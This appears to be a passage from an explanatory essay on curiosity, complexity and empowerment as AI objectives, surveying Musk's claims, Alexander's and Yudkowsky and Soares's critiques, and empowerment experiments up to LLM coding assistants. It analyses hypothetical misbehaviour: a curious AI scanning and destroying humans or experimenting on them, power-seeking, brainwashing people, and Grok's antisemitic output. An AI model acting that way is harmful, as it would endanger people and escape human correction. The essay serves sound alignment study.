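Delahaye and Vidal also build on logical depth, but propose it as the basis of a universal ethics. They value objects that took a long computation to produce, and say that we should preserve, augment and promote such organised complexity. Preserving and augmenting can conflict. If a machine could turn a forest into something with greater logical depth, maximising the total would mean doing so. Putting preservation first would protect the forest, but that requires a separate rule.

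### What Musk and Schmidhuber have said

Musk's argument uses interest instead of complexity. In April 2023 he told Fox News that he planned an AI called TruthGPT, which would try to understand the universe. According to Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI*, he thought such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans because "we are an interesting part of the universe". The Taipei Times (2023) reported the same claim that week. By July he was calling for a maximally curious AI and saying that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars".

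Musk was still making the argument in October 2026. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of his interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, reports that he wanted developers to make AI truth-seeking and curious so that it would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen. He expected a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without trying to rule them.

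Musk gave Isaacson another reason for truth-seeking, which was that training a model to accept contradictory statements could drive it mad. He cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to deliver its crew and to hide the purpose of the mission from them, and decides to deliver them dead. This is an argument for giving an AI consistent instructions, but a perfectly consistent AI could still have no interest in keeping anyone alive.

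Schmidhuber's remarks support both answers. The optimistic one is in the headline of The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). But in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs would be fascinated by life at first, then lose interest once they understood it, as anyone does, and find other AIs their most interesting source of information. He told the consulting firm BCG that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another, and not so much in frogs, humans or ants. He did not find this frightening, since people are not very interested in ants either. The comparison is less reassuring given that people destroy ant nests when they put up buildings.

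### The argument, premise by premise

For curiosity to protect people in the way Musk hopes, all of the following have to be true:

1. The AI wants as much of what is interesting as it can get.
2. People are more interesting than anything else it could do with the same matter and energy.
3. They remain so for as long as the AI has the power to destroy them.
4. The AI can learn what is interesting about people only by keeping them alive.
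5. Whatever it does to people in order to learn from them is good for them.

Survival depends on the first four, and a good life for the survivors depends on the fifth as well. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander challenges all five. He likes curiosity and agrees with Musk that it feels wrong to program one culture's morality into an AI. He also thinks understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan.

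### Interesting compared with what?

Musk compares people with Mars and asteroids, but an AI able to rearrange the solar system could do much more with Mars than leave it as it is. People would have to compete with whatever it could build there. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recommend asking how something that cared only about X could get more of X. They ask this about Schmidhuber's compression goal, but the question also applies to an AI that seeks interest.

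Alexander suggests that an AI that seeks complexity or interest might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting than humans. It might find that the least predictable thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats. It might also score random noise above both, as an AI maximising Kolmogorov complexity would. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are maximised by something people would find very boring.

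A truth-seeking AI has similar alternatives to keeping people around. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free humans are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. If every truth counts equally, an AI can produce an endless supply by adding numbers. If important truths count for more, somebody has to decide what is important, and people's protection may come from that decision rather than from the goal of seeking truth.

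Musk's best reply, which he gave to Patel, is that getting rid of people would make room for very few extra robots. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the whole solar system would gain little energy by taking over the Earth. Humanity is also the only civilisation anyone knows of. If the AI values variety, and each additional robot is worth less to it than the last, keeping people could easily be worth more to it than the extra robots.

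This reply is weaker for an AI that has not yet left the Earth, because that AI would compete with people for land and electricity and would have no larger a share of the Sun's light than we do. The reply also works only if variety counts toward the AI's objective. If the objective is a sum of prediction errors, another square kilometre of random noise adds as much as the first.

### How long would the interest last?

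Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. An AI might learn about human flourishing in the same way and move on. Schmidhuber's remark to Fridman supports this argument, as does the definition of compression progress, under which an agent gets no reward for a pattern it has already learned.

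People keep producing new things, and Musk expects an AI to be curious about where humanity is heading. But those things have to stay interesting to an AI that may know people far better than they know themselves. It might be able to predict much of what they produce, just as a fan who has read forty novels by one author can still enjoy the next but can usually guess how it will go.

Despite this objection, curiosity gives an AI some reason to delay destroying people. Destroying them is irreversible and loses whatever the AI has not yet learned from them, while waiting keeps both options open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying humanity is worth 100 units a year at first, that this value halves every century, and that the best other use of the same resources is always worth 10 units a year. The AI would then keep people for about 330 years. That delay could matter a great deal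 to the people alive during it, and it might give them time to change the AI's goals, if the AI let them. It is still far short of Musk's hope that intelligence will spread and humanity will continue to develop.

### Copies, experiments and reserves

The delay could also be much shorter if the AI didn't need living people. It would then last only until the AI could make good enough copies of them, even if people were endlessly interesting. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies because they were inconvenient, and run simulations, most of them crude. He predicts that it would later lose interest in the simulations too and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

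*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* responds that simulations only work out what follows from what the AI already knows. Whether this response succeeds depends on what the AI is curious about. If it wants to know what this particular civilisation will do next, no simulation can fully replace the original, because small errors in the copy would grow. If it wants general laws of intelligent life, it would probably learn more from a trillion simulated societies than from one real one. Musk's stated mission, to understand the universe, sounds closer to the second aim.

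Even an AI that kept real people might treat them badly. Experimenting on people reveals more about cause and effect than watching them does, so a curious AI has a reason to interfere. Alexander imagines it making half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group, or keeping people in tanks and poking them. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* suggests that the AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture.

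Musk's nature reserve analogy depends on the AI being curious in a way that doesn't harm people. People protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, and laws restrict what visitors and scientists may do. Scientists who were curious about chimpanzees have also kept them in laboratories and infected them with diseases. The analogy therefore gives little reason to expect a curious AI to protect people unless something in its objective makes it prefer observation to experiment.

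Without a formula, Alexander can't calculate how much curiosity any of his scenarios would satisfy, and some may satisfy it less than leaving people alone would. His scenarios show that "people are interesting" is compatible with many different outcomes, most of them terrible for people, but they don't show that a curious AI would kill everyone.

### Could anyone build it?

Alexander also doubts that developers could give an AI the kind of curiosity they intended. If they rewarded it for acting curious, it might explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune, but it could have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by destroying the solar system, because there would be nothing left to learn about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would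 make the world harder to know.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that xAI's chatbot Grok has shown how hard it is to control an AI's goals. After xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that instructions can have unintended effects, but weak evidence about curiosity, because nobody had trained Grok to maximise any measure of curiosity.

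Musk worried that teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what bad behaviour is, and that it might flip from one to the other. People online call this the Waluigi effect, after a Nintendo villain. Alexander sees little evidence for it in practice. He adds that a curious AI could flip too, and might then sterilise the Earth because it preferred boring dust to interesting cities.

Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be maximally curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no reason to obey. This doesn't settle whose orders it should follow, which is the problem that led Musk to propose curiosity.

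Musk has since mentioned an objective that refers to people directly. 虎嗅网 reports that in an interview released on 1 December 2026, he suggested that an AI could maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. Such an AI would not have to find people interesting, but its designers would have to specify how to measure human freedom.

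## What does an agent do when it maximises its own empowerment?

The freedom of action that Musk suggested maximising for humanity resembles empowerment, which researchers first defined for a single agent and its own actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do. An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks situations where its actions could make the most difference, but its designer decides which differences count.

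### Control measured in bits

Empowerment is defined in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off. If the agent controls the switch, an observer who knows what the agent did also knows whether the lamp is on, so the mutual information between the action and the lamp's state is one bit. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the agent does, the mutual information is zero.

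For a sequence of actions *A* and the state *S* that results, the mutual information is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the Shannon entropy of the result, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the actions. The value depends on how the agent picks its actions. If it always turns the lamp on, the result is never in doubt and the mutual information is zero. Empowerment is the highest value that any way of picking actions could give from the current state *r*:

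𝔈(*r*) = max *I*(*A*; *S* | *r*)

The maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities to the possible action sequences. Engineers use the same formula to calculate the capacity of a communication channel, such as a telephone line. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so an agent can have high empowerment while standing still.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state. Someone who knows the actions has no uncertainty left, so *H*(*S*|*A*) is zero and the mutual information equals *H*(*S*). That entropy is highest when the agent picks its actions so that every reachable state is equally likely. With *N* reachable states, the result is

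𝔈 = log₂ *N*

Most early calculations of empowerment assumed that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that lets the agent react to what happens along the way. The empowerment value under this version is never lower than under the fixed-sequence one.

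### A corner, an open floor and a panel of lights

An agent on a large square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It looks two steps ahead, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. On the open floor it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6, which gives 2.58 bits.

If the agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment, it leaves the corner. The number of cells within reach rises from 6 to 8, 11, 12 and then 13 over four moves. After that the agent has no reason to move, because every cell at least two steps from a wall has the same empowerment.

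Adding a control panel to the corner lets an agent standing there set a bank of lights to any of 64 patterns with one action. If the state consists only of position, the panel does not change the agent's empowerment. If the state also includes the lights, the panel alone gives the agent log₂ 64, or 6 bits, of empowerment, and the agent can also set a pattern and then step away.

| Where the agent stands | Lights left out of the state | Lights included in the state |
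|---|---|---|
| Corner with the panel | 6 states, 2.58 bits | 195 states, 7.61 bits |
| Open floor, far from the panel | 13 states, 3.70 bits | 13 states, 3.70 bits |

When the state includes the lights, an agent in the corner stays there. It never needs to touch the panel, because being able to change the lights is enough. The room, the horizon and the formula are the same in both columns, so the designer's description of the state accounts for the difference in behaviour. The lights attract the agent only because it can choose their pattern. A television showing random images traps an agent that seeks prediction errors, but it adds nothing to empowerment because the agent can't control the images. A remote control with 64 channels could add 6 bits.

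### Mazes and boxes

The oldest demonstration, from 2005, used a 10-by-10 maze and the same five actions. The agent looked five steps ahead and sensed only its own position, and its moves always had the same effect. Salge and colleagues report empowerment values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable squares. Squares with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, so an agent could find central places by looking only at its surroundings.

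This preference for central places depends on the horizon. If the agent could get from any square to any other within its horizon, its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and it would have no reason to prefer the centre. Better sensors can have the same effect. If the agent could sense a record of all its actions, each of the 3,125 possible five-step sequences would lead to a different reading, and its empowerment would be 11.6 bits on every square. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know and can do everything see no difference between one place and another.

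A second experiment from 2005 put a box in the middle of an open grid, again with a five-step horizon. When the agent could push the box but sensed only its own position, every square had the same empowerment. When it also sensed the box's position, the squares near the box were the most empowered, because different routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. When the box was fixed, the squares around it were the least empowered, whether or not the agent could sense the box. The agent therefore moves towards objects only if it can move them and can sense where they are.

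### Poles, bicycles, keys and predators

Another common test is to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, supplied the equations of motion and described the system by the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. They did not tell the agent to balance the pole.

An agent has more control over an upright pole than a hanging one because a small push can start it falling either way, and gravity then helps carry it to many other angles and speeds. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), an agent with the same four measurements and no prior knowledge of the dynamics learned to swing the pole up when rewarded for empowerment. The pole ended about as close to upright as it did with agents rewarded directly for its angle. This is good evidence that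 empowerment can produce balancing, because the different rewards were compared on the same task.

Researchers have obtained similar results with other machines. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) describes a motor that swung a pendulum back and forth at full strength for 10 to 13 seconds, then held it upright with tiny adjustments. The researchers supplied the equations and limited the motor's torque to 1 newton metre. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes the acrobot, a two-part pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. It swung itself into a handstand and stayed there. It had three possible actions at each of five steps, making 243 possible sequences.

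In all these tasks, the position people want is also the one that offers the most control, which limits what the tasks show about empowerment. A designer who wanted the pole to hang still would instead get a pole balanced upright. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a goal that is not highly empowered.

The designer also has to choose how precisely the agent can act and sense. An agent that could set and read a position with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment, so researchers add noise or round the measurements. Rounding can create preferences that have no basis in the world. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can move to a position that rounds to either 1 or 2, but from 1.0 every move still rounds to 1, so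 the agent appears to have more control at 1.5.

In the bicycle experiment from the 2012 paper, the agent kept the bicycle going for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. The simulation treated any lean of more than 12 degrees as a fall, after which every action led to the same state forever. A fallen bicycle therefore had an empowerment of log₂ 1, or zero. This rule gave the agent a strong reason to stay upright, much as a maze robot can learn to avoid pits from the end-of-episode signal. If the rider could pick up the bicycle and carry on, falling would reduce empowerment much less.

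Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* cites Mohamed and Rezende's *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) for agents that use keys, block lava and escape predators in grid worlds. Empowerment can explain the use of a key only if the horizon reaches past the door. An agent locked in a room of 12 cells has 3.58 bits of empowerment if it can reach all of them, and a key to another 20 cells raises this to 5 bits. Escaping a predator follows from the formula if the designer's rules stop a captured agent from acting. If capture instead moved the agent to a well-connected part of the grid, the same objective could make it seek out the predator.

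Cannell acknowledges that these worlds are simple and that the agent often starts with a model of how its world works. Without such a model, the agent cannot tell which states would give it control. He expects an agent that seeks empowerment to become curious in order to learn this, but Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent that already has high empowerment where it is can be satisfied while knowing little about the rest of its world.

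### Echoes and mirrors

Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment as the amount of information that an agent's actions can send to its own sensors. An agent can raise this amount without gaining any influence, by finding something that lets it observe its own actions. Cannell's examples are a text world with a command that repeats whatever the agent types and a three-dimensional world with a mirror.

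For example, an agent that can type ten characters from a set of 32 can send itself 50 bits through the echo command. A command that moves a crane to one of eight positions gives it only 3 bits, so the agent would prefer the echo command, even though only the crane can lift anything.

Cannell's remedy is to measure the agent's influence on the future state of the world instead of on its observations. This solves the mirror problem, because an arm can take the same positions whether or not the agent can see them. It works less well for the echo. The repeated text is in a computer's memory or on a screen, which are both part of the world, so the echo is still worth 50 bits if the state includes them. Cannell says that sensor inputs directly affect only a small part of the state, but empowerment counts all the bits the agent can set, however small the part of the world that holds them.

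The designer therefore still has to decide which parts of the state matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by adding to the formula a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control.

Cannell also points out that the formula treats every sequence of actions as available to the agent. For example, typing the right string of characters would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula counts that money as within your reach, although you have no practical way to work out the string. He suggests counting only the states that an agent with realistic computing power could reach.

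An agent that maximises its own empowerment would have no reason to care about anyone else's, even if it could measure influence perfectly. Salge and colleagues describe simulations in which several agents each maximised their own empowerment. In some, all the agents ended up with high empowerment, while in others one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's. Cannell regards an AI that maximises only its own empowerment as the dangerous kind, because it would seek wealth, influence and power with no concern for people. He proposes that an AI maximise other people's empowerment instead.

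### Keeping future paths open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made a more ambitious claim for a related quantity. They proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which it could follow the widest variety of future paths:

*F* = *T*c ∇*S*c(*X*, τ)

*S*c is the entropy of the paths the system could take from state *X* over a time τ. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and *T*c sets the strength of the force. Empowerment counts only the variety an agent can control, but path entropy also includes variety due to chance. In the simulations, random jolts from a simulated heat source supplied that variety.

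The force pushed a particle to the centre of a box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In a puzzle about tool use, a large disc was too big to enter a tube that held a small disc, so the large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the first one. In a puzzle about cooperation, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach.

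Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the two puzzles on tests for animals such as chimpanzees and crows. They suggested the force might be the basis of a general, perhaps universal, model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross started a company, Entropica, to apply the idea to AI, and told Inside Science that the system "self-determines what its own objective is".

The simulations still depended on settings Wissner-Gross and Freer chose. In the cooperation puzzle, they set the masses and drag so that pulling both ends together moved the object much more strongly, and they placed the discs so that success required good timing. With the pole, the force worked only if it was strong enough to lift the pole and τ was longer than the time the pole would take to swing through half a circle. It is reasonable to make an animal test require cooperation, but once freeing an object is a main way to open up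 new paths, a force that pushes towards new paths will tend to free it.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis criticised the work in a 2013 New Yorker article, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*. They objected that the examples were handpicked to suit the theory. An ape offered grapes or cucumbers takes the grapes instead of waiting to keep both options open, and people who marry give up options deliberately, which isn't irrational. Marcus and Davis argued that the theory could handle such cases only by changing what counts as an option each time. Marriage also makes new things possible, such as raising a family together, which a defender could cite in reply. But the theory has no rule for weighing these against the options that marriage removes, just as the empowerment formula has no rule for whether to count the lights on the panel.

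They also called the physics make-believe, since a real cart does not balance a pole by itself. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, answered that physicists often explore what would happen under invented laws. He found the paper sober and interesting, but was less impressed by a promotional video in which Entropica claimed its software could make money trading stocks. Ball wondered whether it had made any money or only done reasonably well in a simple simulation.

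Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula does not produce the first two results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system starts. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide each of ten steps has ten bits of path entropy from any starting point. Moving in any direction therefore leaves the path entropy unchanged, so the force is zero. The walls of the box don't change this, because a particle that bounces off them follows a mirror image of the path it would otherwise have taken.

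Kappen conceded that his argument might fail if the calculation left out part of the system. Such an omission could explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not said that their results required one. If Kappen is right, something other than the published formula moved the particle and the pole. His objection does not apply to the empowerment grid, because an agent in the corner can reach fewer cells than one in the middle.

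### Do people seek empowerment?

The best evidence that people seek empowerment comes from Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two items at a time to make new ones. The game has 720 items and gives no external reward for finding them. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million attempts by 29,493 players.

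They defined an item's empowerment as the number of other items it can help to make, which is simpler than the mutual-information formula. By this measure "human" scores 83 and "alien" scores 1. Players don't know the game's rules in advance, so the researchers trained a model to estimate from the meanings of words what each combination might produce. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choices with a coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used items. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making an item with high empowerment.

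Players may have chosen combinations because they seemed likely to work. This would also favour empowering combinations, since a failed one produces nothing. Brändle and colleagues tested this by comparing successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones. Empowerment, this time calculated from the game's actual rules, still predicted the choices, but with a coefficient of only 0.08. Another analysis that accounted for the chance of success gave 0.12. Players also tended strongly to reuse recent items, partly because the game leaves them on the screen after a failed attempt. Empowerment therefore seems to have influenced players, but much less than the first result suggests.

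Brändle and colleagues then made two smaller versions of an earlier Little Alchemy game, with the same rules for combining items. One kept the familiar names and pictures, and the other used nonsense words and scrambled pictures. Empowerment predicted the choices of the 97 people who played the familiar version, with a coefficient of 0.30. Among the 98 who played the scrambled version, the coefficient was −0.05, which gives no sign that they sought empowerment. Players could seek empowerment only by using what they already knew about the world, such as what a human might make or do.

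Later studies have mostly added support. Lidayan and colleagues cite a study in which adults maximised empowerment and associated it with a feeling of effortless mastery, and another in which children and adults used it as a clue to what causes what. Cannell goes further, saying that empowerment and related measures explain human behaviour better than task reward, even in games with a score. But in the study he cites, by Matusch, Ba and Hafner, empowerment itself was no more closely related to human-like play than the score was.

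People may also have goals of their own. Brändle and colleagues note that a player who wants to make a solar cell would probably combine different things from one who wants to make chicken soup. Either player might collect useful materials along the way. The researchers have not yet tested whether such goals explain the choices as well as empowerment does.

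## Does an AI that maximises human empowerment help people?

An AI that maximised people's empowerment, as Cannell proposes, would protect them better than one with an objective based on complexity or interest, because a dead person can do nothing and so has no empowerment. The AI would have a reason to keep people alive, healthy and well informed. But it would help them get what they want only as far as that also gave them more power.

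### Cannell's argument

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell lists four statements and argues that at least one must be true:

1. Power is not useful for most goals in realistic environments.
2. A highly capable AI would gain nothing from seeking an approximation of empowerment.
3. Such an AI would not learn models of itself and of others.
4. An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

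Cannell rejects the first three because he thinks power helps with nearly any long-term plan and that a highly capable AI would need a model of the world that includes itself and other people. That leaves the fourth. The AI would predict the futures its actions could lead to, find the people in each future, estimate their empowerment and choose its plan accordingly. A selfish AI would do the same with itself in place of the people. Cannell concludes that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers humans also applies to a selfish one.

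This argues that developers could build such an AI if they could build the dangerous kind, but it doesn't show that people would like the result. A commenter on the essay made this point. The commenter also doubted that an AI would learn a usable concept of empowerment from everyday examples, having no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. Cannell replied that the AI would not have to learn the concept, because developers would make empowerment its core objective.

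Most goals call for power, so there is reason to expect people to like the result. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, cite a proof by Turner and colleagues that most goals call for power under certain conditions. Suppose an AI can open only one of two doors for a person. The left door leads to a single outcome, and the right door lets the person choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the person's favourite, an AI that knows nothing else about the person should open the right door, even though a quarter of people would have wanted the left. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that more choice is not guaranteed to help any particular agent.

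### Spending, mistakes and changes of mind

Power is a perfect substitute for someone's goals only if that person is perfectly patient, with a discount factor of 1. Someone with an annual discount factor of 0.95 gives a pleasure fifty years away about 8% of the weight of the same pleasure today, so they care a good deal about what happens while they are still accumulating power.

Commenters objected that the objective would reward the AI for getting people to hoard resources. The usual empowerment formula does favour this, because it counts the states a person could reach at the end of the time horizon and ignores what happens before then. If someone spends £1,000 on a week's holiday and the horizon ends next month, the formula treats the holiday mainly as a loss of £1,000.

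Cannell agreed that a long-term view favours saving over spending, and suggested two remedies. Developers could give the AI a discount rate that matches people's own, although too much discounting would weaken the link between power and people's goals. Or the AI could learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment only for the long term. The "almost" in his title allows for this second remedy, but it is a large concession, since short-term wants cover most of daily life, including meals, company and play. Cannell expects them to be easier to learn than long-term values.

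People also make mistakes with the power they have. One commenter pointed out that fences on stairs and limits on dangerous drugs reduce what people can do, and that most people are glad of them. Cannell answered that injury and addiction reduce people's options far more than a fence does. He said the AI should judge a child's empowerment using its own understanding of stairs, not the child's.

That is a sensible answer for a child, but it also gives the AI a reason to overrule adults. Someone who climbs mountains, gives away their savings or joins a monastery may be deliberately giving up later options. Under this objective, the only difference between a fence at the top of the stairs and a ban on mountaineering is how many options each one saves.

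An AI could also increase people's power by changing what they want. The commenter with the turtle compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing them to want power more. Either way, the person is more powerful from Tuesday on. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to generate the wealth itself. This makes brainwashing inefficient in some cases, but the objective still doesn't penalise it. If someone kept giving the wealth away, changing what they want might become more efficient.

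Cannell accepts that the AI might eventually want to alter people's minds, and expects most such changes to be in their long-term interest. He also finds it plausible that the AI would want people to move their minds onto computers and would favour a smaller biological population. An AI that served only a narrow group might try to end reproduction. He argues that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway, so fixing them could be disastrous. The commenter answered that those values determine what kind of future people get, and that people care how they change.

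Cannell says an altruistic AI and a selfish one would behave alike at first, because both need power to carry out their plans. To tell them apart, he suggests testing them in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings. The experiments so far are much simpler than this, but they show what a helper does when it tries to increase someone else's options.

### Heavy blocks and a lunar lander

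*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped in a grid by blocks too heavy for the person to move. A helper could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. One version of the helper tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Another maximised the person's empowerment, estimated from the number of different end states in 1,000 sampled sequences of moves. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal.

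| Helper's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The helpers that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no new information. The empowering helper avoided this but was slower. In the centre, the person took an average of 4.8 steps with it, compared with 2.6 with a goal-inferring helper that chose between two candidate goals, one of which was correct. The task suited empowerment, because a trapped person needs the blocks moved whatever their goal is.

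Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded only for good landings and 50 with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. To keep the calculation fast, the researchers measured empowerment by how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random sequences of actions. People landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it.

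This is good evidence that an empowerment bonus can help real people, since the two copilots differed only in the bonus. The bonus made the craft slower and steadier, so people could steer it more easily. But the copilot still had a task reward for landing, and the weight on the bonus was only 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground, so a copilot rewarded only for empowerment would have an incentive never to land.

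### Keeping someone out of a dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained most of their helpers without a task reward. They first trained a "leader" to reach an apple in a grid, then trained a helper to maximise the number of states the leader could reach within a certain number of steps. In one grid, the leader needed the helper to stand on a switch that held a door open, and the helper learned to do this when it had a long horizon and put enough weight on the future.

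In another grid, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead-end hallway, so the leader needed no help. But a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. With a longer horizon, the helper stayed out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du and colleagues' method at horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. With that method, the helper opened the door in the earlier grid only at 3 steps, and blocked the hallway at 3 and 12, so no horizon they tried gave good behaviour in both grids.

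A longer horizon helps in this case because the leader can walk back out of the hallway. If a door locked behind the leader, a longer horizon would make things worse, because the options outside would grow as the helper looked further ahead while the options inside would stay few. Many of the choices people care about most, such as having a child, are more like a hallway with a locking door.

In two larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure called immediate choice, which is the entropy of the leader's next action. In a game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, helpers that maximised this measure did about as well as helpers rewarded for apples. In a game of tag, a team of three helpers that maximised immediate choice protected the leader better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. They suggest this was because immediate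 choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed only when something went wrong.

These helpers had some information about the leader's goals, because the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which they had already trained to collect apples or escape. Maximising immediate choice can also lead a helper to favour an indecisive leader. A leader that is equally likely to take any of five actions has the maximum of 2.32 bits, while a leader that knows exactly where it is going has none, even on an open floor.

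### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Most of this research, including Vivek Myers and colleagues' 2024 method for estimating a person's influence on the future, used grids or simple video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write programs. Such assistants often write too much code, misjudge what the programmer intended and leave the programmer to fix the result.

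The researchers reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing predictable text. They therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable part and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. To build the training examples, they cut a program at a random point and used a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text that followed. They kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, pieces with probabilities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.5 give running products of 0.95, 0.87 and 0.44, so the example ends after the second piece.

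When another language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people try both the assistant and a model without this training that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

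| | Empowerment training | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The simulated test gives better evidence for the stopping rule, because both assistants had trained on the same programs. In the human study, people may simply have preferred fewer and shorter suggestions.

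Neither test shows what would happen if an assistant maximised empowerment. The training never measures how a programmer's choices affect the finished program. It uses the unpredictability of those choices as an upper limit on their influence, but a variable's name can be as hard to predict as the choice of method. A pretrained language model estimates what is predictable, so much of the assistant's tact may come from the text that model was trained on.

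### The person in the hallway

Each of these helpers served only one person. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, since retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their grids, a user and a bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal. They weren't competing, and could stand on the goal square together. The assistant knew neither person's goal and maximised one of four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' measure of varied end positions, the number of reachable states, or the entropy of those states.

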